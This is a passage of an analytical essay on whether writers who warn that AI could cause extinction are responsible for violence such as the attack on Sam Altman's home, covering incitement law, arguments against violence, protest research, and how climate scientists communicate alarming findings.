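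The duty Howard describes would be oppressive if every faint risk counted heavily, because even news reports of attacks and histories of terrorism may inspire imitators. In an article on the duties of internet platforms, Howard uses a narrower category, "dangerous advocacy", for speech that endangers people by advocating clearly wrongful harms. A forecast does not advocate harm, so it falls outside this category. The sensible conclusion is that a writer needs a very good excuse for advocating violence, if it can be excused at all, whereas an ordinary public interest in the subject is enough to justify the small risk of a forecast.

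People may also have duties that don't depend on having done anything wrong. In *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech*, Howard (2019) bases a duty to argue against dangerous expression on the duty to rescue. Someone who passes a drowning child must help if he safely can, even if he did not push the child in. An alarmed reader who is drifting towards violence may ignore politicians and police but listen to the researcher who alarmed him. If so, the researcher can do unusual good with little effort by explaining why violence would be wrong.

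A formulaic condemnation of violence would do little to prevent it. According to The AI Daily Brief, the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that condemnations by leading advocates of a pause sound like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice". He may be unfair to people who have condemned violence at length for years, but his complaint suggests a reasonable standard, which is that a condemnation should explain itself well enough to persuade a reader who is actually tempted.

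### Degrees of blame

The researcher's state of mind greatly affects how blameworthy he is. If he published the forecast hoping that a reader would attack someone, he did something very wrong, even though every word was true. If he had no such hope but knowingly took a substantial risk of an attack without adequate justification, he was reckless. He was negligent if he never noticed a risk that a reasonable person in his position would have noticed. Recklessness is usually worse than negligence because a reckless person knowingly risks other people's safety.

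Since the April attack put people who warn about AI on notice, most of the argument is about whether they are reckless, and in particular whether they are justified in issuing their warnings. Truth matters mainly because a true and important warning is much easier to justify than a false one. It is not a complete defence, since truthfully saying where someone is hiding can get them killed. Falsehood doesn't prove guilt either, because a researcher who checked the evidence carefully but was wrong is less to blame than one who guessed correctly.

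The more harm an error could do, the more carefully a writer should check for it. In the comments on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten, one reader proposed that people have a particular moral duty to check their facts before accusing someone of conduct that might get that person attacked. Another objected that people shouldn't exaggerate in any case. The first agreed but replied that the right amount of checking still depends on what is at stake. That seems correct, and it means that accusations need more checking than most technical claims. Someone who writes that a named executive knows his product will kill people needs evidence about both the product and what the executive knows.

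Naming a target also concentrates the risk on one person, whereas a forecast that alarms ten million people spreads the danger over everyone they might blame. A name is sometimes essential, because nobody can check a finding about an AI model without knowing which model it concerns, and voters need to know who made a decision. A home address almost never is, and after the attack some people in the technology industry criticised news outlets for publishing Altman's. Another commenter on Alexander's essay said that he deletes remarks on his own site that reveal where someone lives, a habit he traced to the murder of John Lennon outside his apartment building in 1980.

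A speaker's responsibility also depends on what they know about a particular listener. PauseAI's moderator warned Moreno-Gama over his December message, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The remark was ambiguous, but it came from an identifiable person, which gave the moderator reason enough to respond to him. The authors whose videos he had watched knew nothing about him. It is much easier to judge now than it was in December whether a warning was enough.

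### The law of incitement and threats

Courts and legislatures have had to turn similar considerations into rules, which differ most in the state of mind they require and in how close the violence must be.

| Rule | Minimum state of mind | Must violence be imminent? | Can praising an attack be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, incitement | Intent | Yes | Only if it is meant and likely to cause an imminent crime |
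| United States, threats | Recklessness | No | Only if it amounts to a threat |
| Britain, encouraging terrorism | Recklessness | No | Yes, if the public could infer that they should imitate it |
| European Union, public provocation | Intent | No, but it must create a danger of an attack | Yes, if it advocates terrorism |

The American rule on incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had organised a televised rally at which speakers advocated violence against black Americans and Jews. It held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. As in Mill's example, whether speech can be punished depends on whether the audience has time to reflect. The forecast meets none of the Court's conditions. Even a book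 that openly recommended attacking AI companies at an unspecified date would probably be legal in the United States.

*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) concerned a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi that began in 1966. Charles Evers, one of its organisers, warned that people who broke the boycott would have their necks broken. Some supporters used violence, and the merchants sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the organisers, noting that the violence had not followed promptly on Evers's speeches. It also held that people are not liable for violence merely because they belong to the same movement as those who commit it. To hold Evers liable, the merchants would have had to show that he authorised, directed, ratified or incited the violence.

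A later case, *Mckesson v. Doe*, put this protection in some doubt. A federal appeals court accepted that a protest organiser could be liable in negligence for an injury that another protester caused. A lower court eventually dismissed the claim, but Inazu, who calls the theory misguided, points out that it still stands. If courts extended it from organisers to authors, an injured executive could sue a researcher for failing to foresee what one reader in ten million would do.

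In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the case of a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness to convict someone of making threats. A speaker is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial risk that others will take his words as threatening violence. The Court still requires intent, a higher standard, for incitement. A forecast of extinction is frightening, but it doesn't threaten anyone with violence from the speaker or his allies.

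Lists of names come closer to a threat. In the 1990s anti-abortion activists published "wanted"-style posters of doctors and contributed to the Nuremberg Files, a website that named abortion providers, crossing out those who had been murdered and showing the wounded in grey. Several doctors had been murdered after similar posters appeared. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the activists' liability by six votes to five, even though the names were accurate. The material contained no explicit threat, but the majority reasoned that, in this context, the doctors would understand it as a threat to kill them. The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama, which listed executives and their addresses, resembles this material far more than any risk claim does.

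British law goes further: section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, directly or indirectly. The publisher must intend to encourage people to commit terrorism or be reckless about whether the statement will do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that it actually encouraged anyone. A careless author who celebrated the attack on Altman's home as an example to others could risk prosecution. The forecast's author would not, even if careless, because a reasonable person doesn't understand a prediction of catastrophe as encouragement to commit terrorism.

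The European Union's Directive 2017/541 requires member states to punish public provocation to commit terrorism. A person commits this offence by spreading a message that advocates terrorism and creates a danger that someone will commit it, if the person intends to incite a terrorist offence. According to the preamble, the directive is not meant to restrict information for scientific, academic or reporting purposes, and it does not cover radical or polemical views in public debate. Member states may have stricter laws of their own.

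### Andreessen's claim

According to The AI Daily Brief, Marc Andreessen said that people who spread an apocalypse cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. This is the newsletter's paraphrase, so his exact claim may have been narrower. As a statement of American law, it is wrong about people who publish forecasts, because they don't intend violence and their words don't make it imminent. Calling the suspect a follower adds little to the legal case. Under *Claiborne Hardware*, even an organisation's leader isn't liable merely because a member is violent, and PauseAI and Stop AI both told Goldman that the suspect had never been a member. The answer would change if someone had urged him to attack that night or helped him do it.

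Andreessen may have meant that the law ought to hold such people responsible. If so, it would have to treat other speakers the same way. Inazu also discusses Donald Trump's words before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and thinks the liberties that ought to protect a protest organiser may well protect Trump too.

The moral question needs a separate answer from the legal one, because legislators and judges have reasons to tolerate speech that is wrong. Howard (2019) distinguishes whether people have a duty to refrain from certain speech from whether the state should enforce that duty. Whether the state should enforce it depends on how often officials make mistakes, whether they would abuse the power, and whether arguing back works better than coercion, none of which bears on whether the speaker behaved well. Some legal scholars accept that reckless or negligent speech can do harm but still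 want speech crimes to require intent, because they fear that a lower standard would deter legitimate speech. A researcher who treats the limits of incitement law as the limits of decent conduct mistakes this precaution for a judgement about ethics.

Wright absolves writers of what their readers do, yet thinks that some lawful speech deserves moral condemnation. Both views can be right if the writer is responsible for taking an unjustified risk and the attacker for the attack. A careless accusation is then equally wrong whether a reader acts on it or everyone ignores it. On this view, critics who want to show that a researcher did wrong should examine what he published, how well he had checked it and what he could have left out. A later firebombing can draw their attention to the text, but it can't replace that examination.

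## Does believing that AI could kill everyone justify violence?

Some critics think that a forecast of extinction justifies violence however carefully it is worded, so anyone who publishes one and then condemns an attack must be insincere or confused. The blogger Sean Goedecke reports that many people refused to believe AI researchers were really afraid, reasoning that people who feared extinction would surely have turned violent by now.

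Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. If anyone builds AI far more capable than people, everyone will probably die.
2. Any act that prevents everyone's death is justified.
3. Violence against the people who build AI would prevent it.
4. Violence against them is therefore justified.
5. People who assert the first premise condemn violence, so they either don't believe it or lack the courage to act on it.

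The forecast is only the first premise. The conclusion also depends on the second, a moral claim, and the third, a claim about politics and industry. The charge of insincerity works only against someone who accepts all three. A person who rejects the second or third can fully believe the forecast and consistently condemn violence.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected many posts that make the charge, and describes it as a trap. If people who warn of extinction support violence, they are treated as monsters whom somebody must stop, and if they oppose it, they evidently don't mean what they say and everyone can ignore them. He also describes a variant in which nobody may state the forecast, because somebody who believed it might support violence.

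### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered these critics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026 after the attack on Altman's home. He first admits that he does want some force. Every law depends on it, since a person who won't pay his taxes, then won't pay the fine, and finally tries to escape from jail may be shot. But in a well-run state, force comes from only a few sources and follows rules that anyone can learn, so people can foresee and avoid it. Nobody can avoid a stranger's private violence by obeying a rule. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would put the specialised chips behind large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Altman would have to obey it like everyone else, and its enforcement is the only force he should have to fear.

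A reader from Russia pointed out in the comments that some states write laws so that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish anyone they like. Yudkowsky's distinction doesn't cover that kind of force, and he limits it to states that work well.

Yudkowsky then argues that the forecast isn't false, or unsayable, just because someone could use it to argue for violence. To think otherwise is the fallacy of appeal to consequences. He mocks this reasoning by imagining that the laws of physics forbid any event that would be useful to violent people. The mockery is fair, since a true report that a factory is poisoning a town's water stays true even if an angry resident might attack the owner.

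Most of the essay is about the third premise. Yudkowsky argues that no person or company is essential to AI. If the head of a leading laboratory tried to close it, the owners would replace him. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed, and its researchers would find new jobs. Researchers often excuse their work by saying that somebody else would do it, and Yudkowsky thinks this is true, whether or not it excuses them.

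Partial success also achieves much less here than in other causes. Preventing one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, and preventing two keeps out about twice as much. But on Yudkowsky's account, if 5% of AI research were stopped, everyone would still die, slightly later. Only a ban that holds everywhere would help, and individual violence can't produce one. He compares a desperate believer to a parent whose child has cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the child, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

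One commenter thought the comparison would not persuade the people who most need to hear it. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but an executive has some influence on AI, and a would-be attacker probably exaggerates that influence rather than inventing it.

Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. He shows that an attack would achieve very little, but even a slight delay has some value. A reader of *Terrorism is bad actually*, an essay against violence by another writer worried about AI, asked whether violence might at least give people another month or two of normal life with their families. With eight billion lives at risk, even lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Someone who reasons this way won't be stopped by hearing that violence probably wouldn't work. They also need to know that it could make extinction more likely, in which case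 the same arithmetic would count against violence.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence would make AI harder to control. Control would require governments to cooperate, especially those of the United States and China, and China would probably refuse to deal with a movement it associated with attacks. Voters would hear about a crime rather than the risk from AI. Officials would move decisions about AI into closed meetings run by defence agencies. Companies would cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits, and their frightened leaders might develop AI faster.

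These effects are plausible, and the reaction to the April attack fits some of them: within days, critics used the attack against people who had always opposed violence. But the post offers no measurements, and its author told a commenter that he had left out the best opposing case for fear that people would quote it out of context. That is understandable, but it means readers have seen only one side. The conclusion that violence would do more harm than good rests on informed judgement rather than data about AI.

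### Do violent movements fail?

Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements are more successful, especially in countries with functioning police, but he doesn't cite any. Several commenters asked him which statistics he meant.

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, first published as an article in 2008. *Why Civil Resistance Works* compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and reports that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that far more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign.

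All of these were mass campaigns to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. Campaigners against AI want a law, and a lone attacker isn't a campaign. The comparison is also weak because people may take up arms when their situation is already hopeless. Violent campaigns would then fail more often even if violence didn't cause the failure.

Later research has complicated these findings. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that many of the campaigns classified as nonviolent included riots or fights with police, and that strictly peaceful campaigns succeeded no more often than these mixed ones. Chenoweth reported the same year that success had become rarer for both nonviolent and violent campaigns. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones.

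In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the US government classed as terrorist and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. His study can't show how the same groups would have fared with peaceful methods.

For American politics, Omar Wasow's study of black-led protests in the 1960s is more informative. Wasow found that nonviolent protests moved nearby voters towards the Democrats, then the party more closely linked to civil rights, while violent protests had the opposite effect. He used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, to separate the effect of the protests from that of local conditions. He estimated that violent protests moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968.

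A mostly peaceful movement can also have a violent fringe, which researchers call a radical flank. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found in 2015 that armed groups fighting alongside a peaceful mass campaign had no clear overall effect on its success, but tended to reduce the number of people who took part. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that reading about a radical group made participants more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderate group looked reasonable by contrast. The experiments measured the opinions of people reading short descriptions, not what legislators do after an attempted murder. Still, the finding challenges the claim that a violent fringe always damages its cause.

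One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that violent movements that win get to write the history, as the American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks did, and that governments have good reason to teach people that violence fails. The commenter also noted that some former members of the Weathermen, an American group that planted bombs in the 1970s, later held university posts. Others replied that these careers don't show that the group achieved its aims, and that neither revolution took place in a country with a functioning modern police force.

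Another commenter had reviewed the research a few months earlier. He was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. He relied partly on a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read about protests. Reading about peaceful protests made people more favourable to the cause, while reading about violent ones made almost no difference on average, so these experiments don't support the idea that violence reliably reduces public sympathy for a movement. The first commenter suspected that journals would be reluctant to publish a paper showing that violence works, which is a reasonable worry about the whole field.

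On balance, the evidence favours peaceful movements, and none of it suggests that an attack by one person would produce an international treaty. But the evidence is too coarse to be the only basis for condemning violence.

### The 2023 article

Many critics doubt Yudkowsky's sincerity on this subject because of an article he wrote for TIME in March 2023. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden computing cluster, the allied countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs.

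People soon quoted Yudkowsky as wanting to bomb or even nuke data centres. He calls these quotations fabricated, and the article contains neither phrase. In notes added within two days, he explained that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation by the other country. VICE's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is close to the text, because the article does rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Critics could also point to an off-the-cuff remark from before the article appeared, in which Yudkowsky imagined a treaty that provided for the use of nuclear weapons. He later withdrew the example and apologised.

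After the attack on Altman's home, Liron Shapira debated the article with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026). Shapira argued that any treaty worth signing is ultimately backed by force, so describing that force is not a call for violence. Alioto thought the word "airstrike" made the article a call for violence. He would have accepted "sufficient deterrent", even though he agreed that this could include military action.

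If both wordings permit the same airstrike, the vaguer one only makes the writer's proposal harder to see. Yudkowsky defends his bluntness partly on these grounds, citing George Orwell's complaint about euphemisms that hide the harm a policy does. He adds that countries may end up at war by accident if nobody tells them clearly what would provoke one.

Alioto's other, better objection was that the article makes no exception for countries that never signed the treaty. A reader of a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, similarly objected that this went well beyond an enforceable international treaty. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them and called his proposal extraordinary, though he pointed to Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent. A country that receives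 a clear warning can still avoid the strike, so the force would be predictable, but its legality is much more doubtful. People can reasonably call the plan reckless or illegal, but it is a plan for governments and gives no private person permission to do anything.

The end of the debate shows how easily the two meanings of "violence" get mixed up. Shapira asked whether someone who thinks extinction is likely should condone violence, and Alioto at first called this a valid argument. When Shapira made clear that he meant attacks like the one on Altman's home, Alioto categorically rejected it. Much of the five-step argument's appeal comes from this double meaning.

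### Wrong, or merely useless?

The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), calls violence the "predictable endpoint" of the belief that AI could kill everyone. As evidence he cites Yudkowsky's answer to a journalist who asked why he wasn't violent himself. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether news that he had carried out an attack would lead the journalist to conclude that everyone was now safe from AI. Tan notes that this is not the same as saying that violence is wrong, and calls the restraint "strategic, not moral".

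Tan draws too much from one answer, but he points to a real weakness. If a writer condemns violence only because it wouldn't work, a frightened reader who thinks it would work has no reason left to hold back. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised another problem, that long explanations of why terrorism would fail make ordinary people nervous, because they expected to hear simply that it is wrong and can't tell what else such a clever speaker might talk himself into.

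Yudkowsky deliberately argues that "it would not work" because, he writes, that is an answer for everyone, whereas an appeal to the good morals of people who fear AI would persuade only some listeners. Mowshowitz says that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He also defends people who mention only the practical point, because he thinks nearly everyone already agrees about the morality and the practical point is less obvious. He compares their critics to someone who asks a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and takes offence at having had to ask.

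He is right that leaving a reason out doesn't prove that a person rejects it. But stating the moral reason takes one sentence, and although nearly everyone agrees with it, the few readers tempted by violence may not.

One such reason is that there are things people may not do to others, even for a very good result. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use the visitor's organs to save five patients. If there are such prohibitions and they cover this violence, the second premise is false whether or not the violence would succeed. Some philosophers think such prohibitions stop applying when enough lives are at stake, and extinction is the obvious case. But even they would need good grounds for believing that the killing would save everyone, and nobody has them.

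Self-defence normally requires an imminent threat and no peaceful way to avert it, so it is hard to justify violence against the people who build AI as humanity defending itself. AI developers aren't trying to kill anyone, many of them sincerely dispute the danger, and governments still have the power to stop them. One commenter asked what people should do if governments refuse to act. Campaigners who lose a vote still have a peaceful option, because they can try again.

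Another reason to reject violence is that people can't fully trust their own judgement. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people evolved to believe sincerely that they were serving the group while they seized power for themselves. The feeling that some terrible act would do great good is therefore poor evidence that it would. He proposes a flat rule, "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". When philosophers ask him to imagine that killing one innocent person would certainly save five, he answers that a human being can't have that certainty, though he admits that this is partly a dodge.

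Yudkowsky says he accepts the rule because breaking it has awful consequences, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants murder condemned as wrong in itself. But it covers the case that the practical argument leaves open, because it applies most strongly to someone convinced that violence would work. When people asked him in April whether he would approve of terrorism if it were effective, he said that this was not his view and referred them to the 2008 essay. The same distrust should extend to the forecast of extinction, although other people can correct a mistaken forecast and can't undo a killing.

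Another argument against violence, emphasised in *Terrorism is bad actually*, is the value of public order. When only the state may use force, a weak person can sue a powerful company and win because the facts are on his side. Many people have believed that they were saving their country or the world, and some were right. If all of them had used violence, everybody would have been worse off, including those with the best causes. A commenter replied that this system protects some truths better than others. The first reader's worry about imminent extinction applies here too, since institutions can't help people who are already dead. But nobody knows that extinction is imminent, and if it is, people will need to trust one another to prevent it.

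### What a writer can truthfully say

Someone who publishes a forecast of extinction can honestly say that it doesn't justify attacking anyone. Writers who believe an attack would be wrong even if it helped can say that too. They can also say there is good reason to think an attack would make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

A writer should not say that violence never works, because the research doesn't show that and readers who know some history will stop trusting him. He can accurately say that peaceful mass campaigns have succeeded more often than violent ones, that terrorist groups have rarely achieved their political goals, and that no one has studied the question for AI. If he supports an enforced treaty, he can't truthfully claim to oppose all force. He can say that he wants governments to make rules that people can know and obey, and that he wants nobody else to use force.

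## How do climate scientists present alarming findings?

Climate scientists have argued for almost forty years about how much doubt to include in a warning. Activists have exaggerated their findings and opponents have misquoted them, so AI researchers can learn from how both groups used particular wordings.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

The hot, dry summer of 1988 made global warming a major news story in the United States. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, the American climatologist Stephen Schneider (1988) welcomed the attention but disliked the coverage, which linked droughts and forest fires to the greenhouse effect with little discussion of the evidence. He feared that a cold, wet summer the next year would cost scientists some of their credibility. He also described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists must include caveats to be loyal to the scientific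 method but also need an audience to help prevent harm. A twenty-second television item could reach 50 million people but left no time for caveats.

Schneider repeated the idea in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, which people have quoted ever since, usually in part. He said that scientists promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but", which means including every doubt. But he said they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support, which they can win only through heavy publicity. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he went on, and say little about any doubts. He said that no formula could solve the problem and that each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", adding, "I hope that means being both."

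Critics usually quoted the scary scenarios and left out the bind and the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further, attributing to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth" in the newsletter of the American Physical Society. Schneider had never said them, but Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about soundbites and had campaigned for years against the idea that the end justifies the means.

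His account of what he meant is convincing, but even the full quotation is somewhat awkward for him. "We have to" can be read as describing a pressure or as recommending that scientists give in to it. Also, if honesty and effectiveness need balancing, a scientist may sometimes have to give up a little honesty. The 1988 editorial does call the choice a trade-off between conflicting values.

Schneider's practical suggestions avoid this difficulty. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He compared a region's summer weather to a roll of dice with 120 faces. The greenhouse effect replaces some of the cold faces with warm ones. One hot summer can't show that the dice are loaded, but it is easy to see why loaded dice should produce more hot summers. He also advised scientists to back up short public statements with articles and books that contain the caveats, and to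 say which of their probabilities are subjective. He wanted them to tell audiences that science can address what may happen and how likely it is, but that deciding what to do about it is a choice about values.

### The IPCC's vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, turned a similar distinction into a rule. Its scientists assess published research for governments, and their reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can describe the effects of a given level of emissions and what it would take to avoid them, but they don't recommend a particular tax or treaty. Government delegates then approve each report's summary line by line. In October 2018, delegates from over 130 countries spent a week on this and worked through the last night, according to IISD's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018).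 Governments can't easily disown a text they have approved this way, but the procedure also gives cautious governments a chance to soften it.

The IPCC also standardised its words for uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Each likelihood term covers a fixed range of probabilities. The table gives the likelihood scale and shows how volunteers in an experiment understood four of its terms.

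| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, words alone | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not tested | Not tested |

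In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability its writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only terms such as "very likely", some could also look up the official probability range for each term, and others saw the range printed next to the term. A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Being able to look up the ranges helped only slightly. Printing them in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

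The volunteers' estimates were too close to 50% at both ends of the scale, so a nearly certain finding sounds doubtful and a remote danger sounds quite probable. The typical volunteer who saw only words thought a "very unlikely" event had a one-in-three chance. A larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, found the same pattern in every sample. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommended always printing numbers beside the words and redefining the terms to match ordinary usage.

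Words can also suggest things their writer didn't intend. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one experiment, people took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". The positive phrase also made people more worried in some experiments, but not in others.

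Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggested giving both figures. They also asked authors to describe outcomes that are improbable but very damaging, since these can matter most to a decision. Authors can follow both suggestions without weakening a finding. The meaning of the IPCC's probabilities is itself disputed, because its scientists derive them with incompatible statistical methods. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that they express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis. An ordinary reader is unlikely to understand "90%" that way.

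### Twelve years to save the planet

Despite all this care, the IPCC's best-known recent finding became a slogan. The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) projected that warming would "likely" reach 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. It also reported that in scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Risks were higher at 1.5°C than in 2018, and higher still at 2°C, but none of these findings set a date for a catastrophe.

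But 2030 appeared in both the projection and the scenarios, and because it was twelve years away, headline writers announced that the world had twelve years to avoid catastrophe. The following January, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people fear "the world is going to end in 12 years" unless governments deal with global warming. She later mocked people who had taken this literally, according to TheBlaze.

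Myles Allen, a climate physicist at Oxford, was the lead author responsible for the report's estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Allen (2019) shows that the date depends heavily on small differences in current warming and its rate. If warming stood at 1°C and rose by slightly more than 0.2°C a decade, it would reach 1.5°C around 2040. If it already stood at 1.2°C and rose by 0.25°C a decade, the remaining 0.3°C would take twelve years. Both sets of figures were within the range of uncertainty, so people who used the slogan were treating the early end of a range as a deadline.

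He thought the slogan was misleading even if it meant only that people had twelve years to act. Halving emissions by 2030 would require starting immediately, and would give only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Missing the target would not make further cuts pointless, because every additional half a degree of warming matters.

Other climate scientists objected too. Kate Marvel of NASA said that climate change "isn't a cliff we fall off — it's a slope we slide down", according to Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019). Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University worried that twelve years might sound like plenty of time. But they did not all agree on how much simplification was fair. The presidential candidate Beto O'Rourke said that the world had "no more than 12 years to take incredibly bold action". Check Your Fact's *Beto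 O’Rourke Fumbles Climate Change Stat* (2019) judged this inaccurate, but The Washington Times reported that the climate scientist Michael Mann called it accurate.

Scientific American's *Don’t Fact-Check Scientific Judgment Calls* defended politicians like O'Rourke, arguing that the IPCC had offered an expert judgement, which people can reasonably paraphrase in several ways. The column added that newspapers had used the same crisis language in their own headlines. This is a fair defence of O'Rourke, who was talking about when to act, but it wouldn't cover a claim that the world will end on a certain date.

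The most thorough criticism, *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), traces the slogan back to 1992, when governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, scientists converted the limit into a budget of carbon dioxide the world could still emit, and others worked out how long the budget would last at current emissions. Each step made the danger easier to grasp, and Asayama and colleagues accept that the sense of urgency helped start a youth movement.

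They argue, though, that setting a deadline encourages people to extend it. Governments could let warming pass 1.5°C for a while and promise to bring temperatures down later. They could also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would delay the deadline without reducing emissions. Talk of an emergency could help someone justify authoritarian rule, and people who focus on a single date may ignore whether a policy is fair. The public may also stop trusting climate scientists if the date passes and no disaster follows.

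Asayama and colleagues offer these as predictions and don't measure any of them. Some have since been tested as deadlines passed. In 2017, prominent climate experts and officials published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what people were supposed to do now that the three years were over. In 2024, average warming for a calendar year exceeded 1.5°C for the first time. This did not settle the IPCC's projection, which Carbon Brief's *The IPCC’s special report on climate change at 1.5C* had explained concerns a longer-term average. But anyone who had expected sudden catastrophe at that temperature could see that it hadn't happened.

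Opponents of climate policy also used the slogan, and its exaggeration made it easier to dismiss a date that was roughly right. A video with hundreds of thousands of views mocked the idea of "12 years left" and argued that 2052 was the more important date in the report. Jacob and Lloyd Parry write in *Video misrepresents UN panel's global warming projections* that experts now expect warming to reach 1.5°C in the early 2030s, which is closer to the early end of the report's range than the late end.

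Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to contradict the slogan openly, and complained that it and most climate scientists had kept silent. The complaint was a little unfair by the time they published. In March 2019 Jim Skea, a co-chair of the report, had told reporters that the IPCC "did not say we have 12 years left to save the world", according to PolitiFact. Allen's article followed in April. But a correction by individuals is easier to miss than one from the institution named in the slogan. Allen also explained that scientists hesitate to criticise environmental slogans because people who want to dismiss the whole problem seize on their words. He spoke up anyway, partly because a colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children.

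### Understatement and overstatement

Activists exaggerated the 2018 findings, but several researchers think that climate scientists tend to understate the danger. In 2013 *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, compared IPCC projections with later measurements. In 2001 the panel projected that sea levels would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. None of the panel's projections before then included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Temperatures rose about as much as the panel projected, except that its first report, in 1990, projected too much warming.

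Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Fear of being called alarmist may add to this, and they cite the attacks on Schneider as an example. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) argue that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty also makes its reporting conservative.

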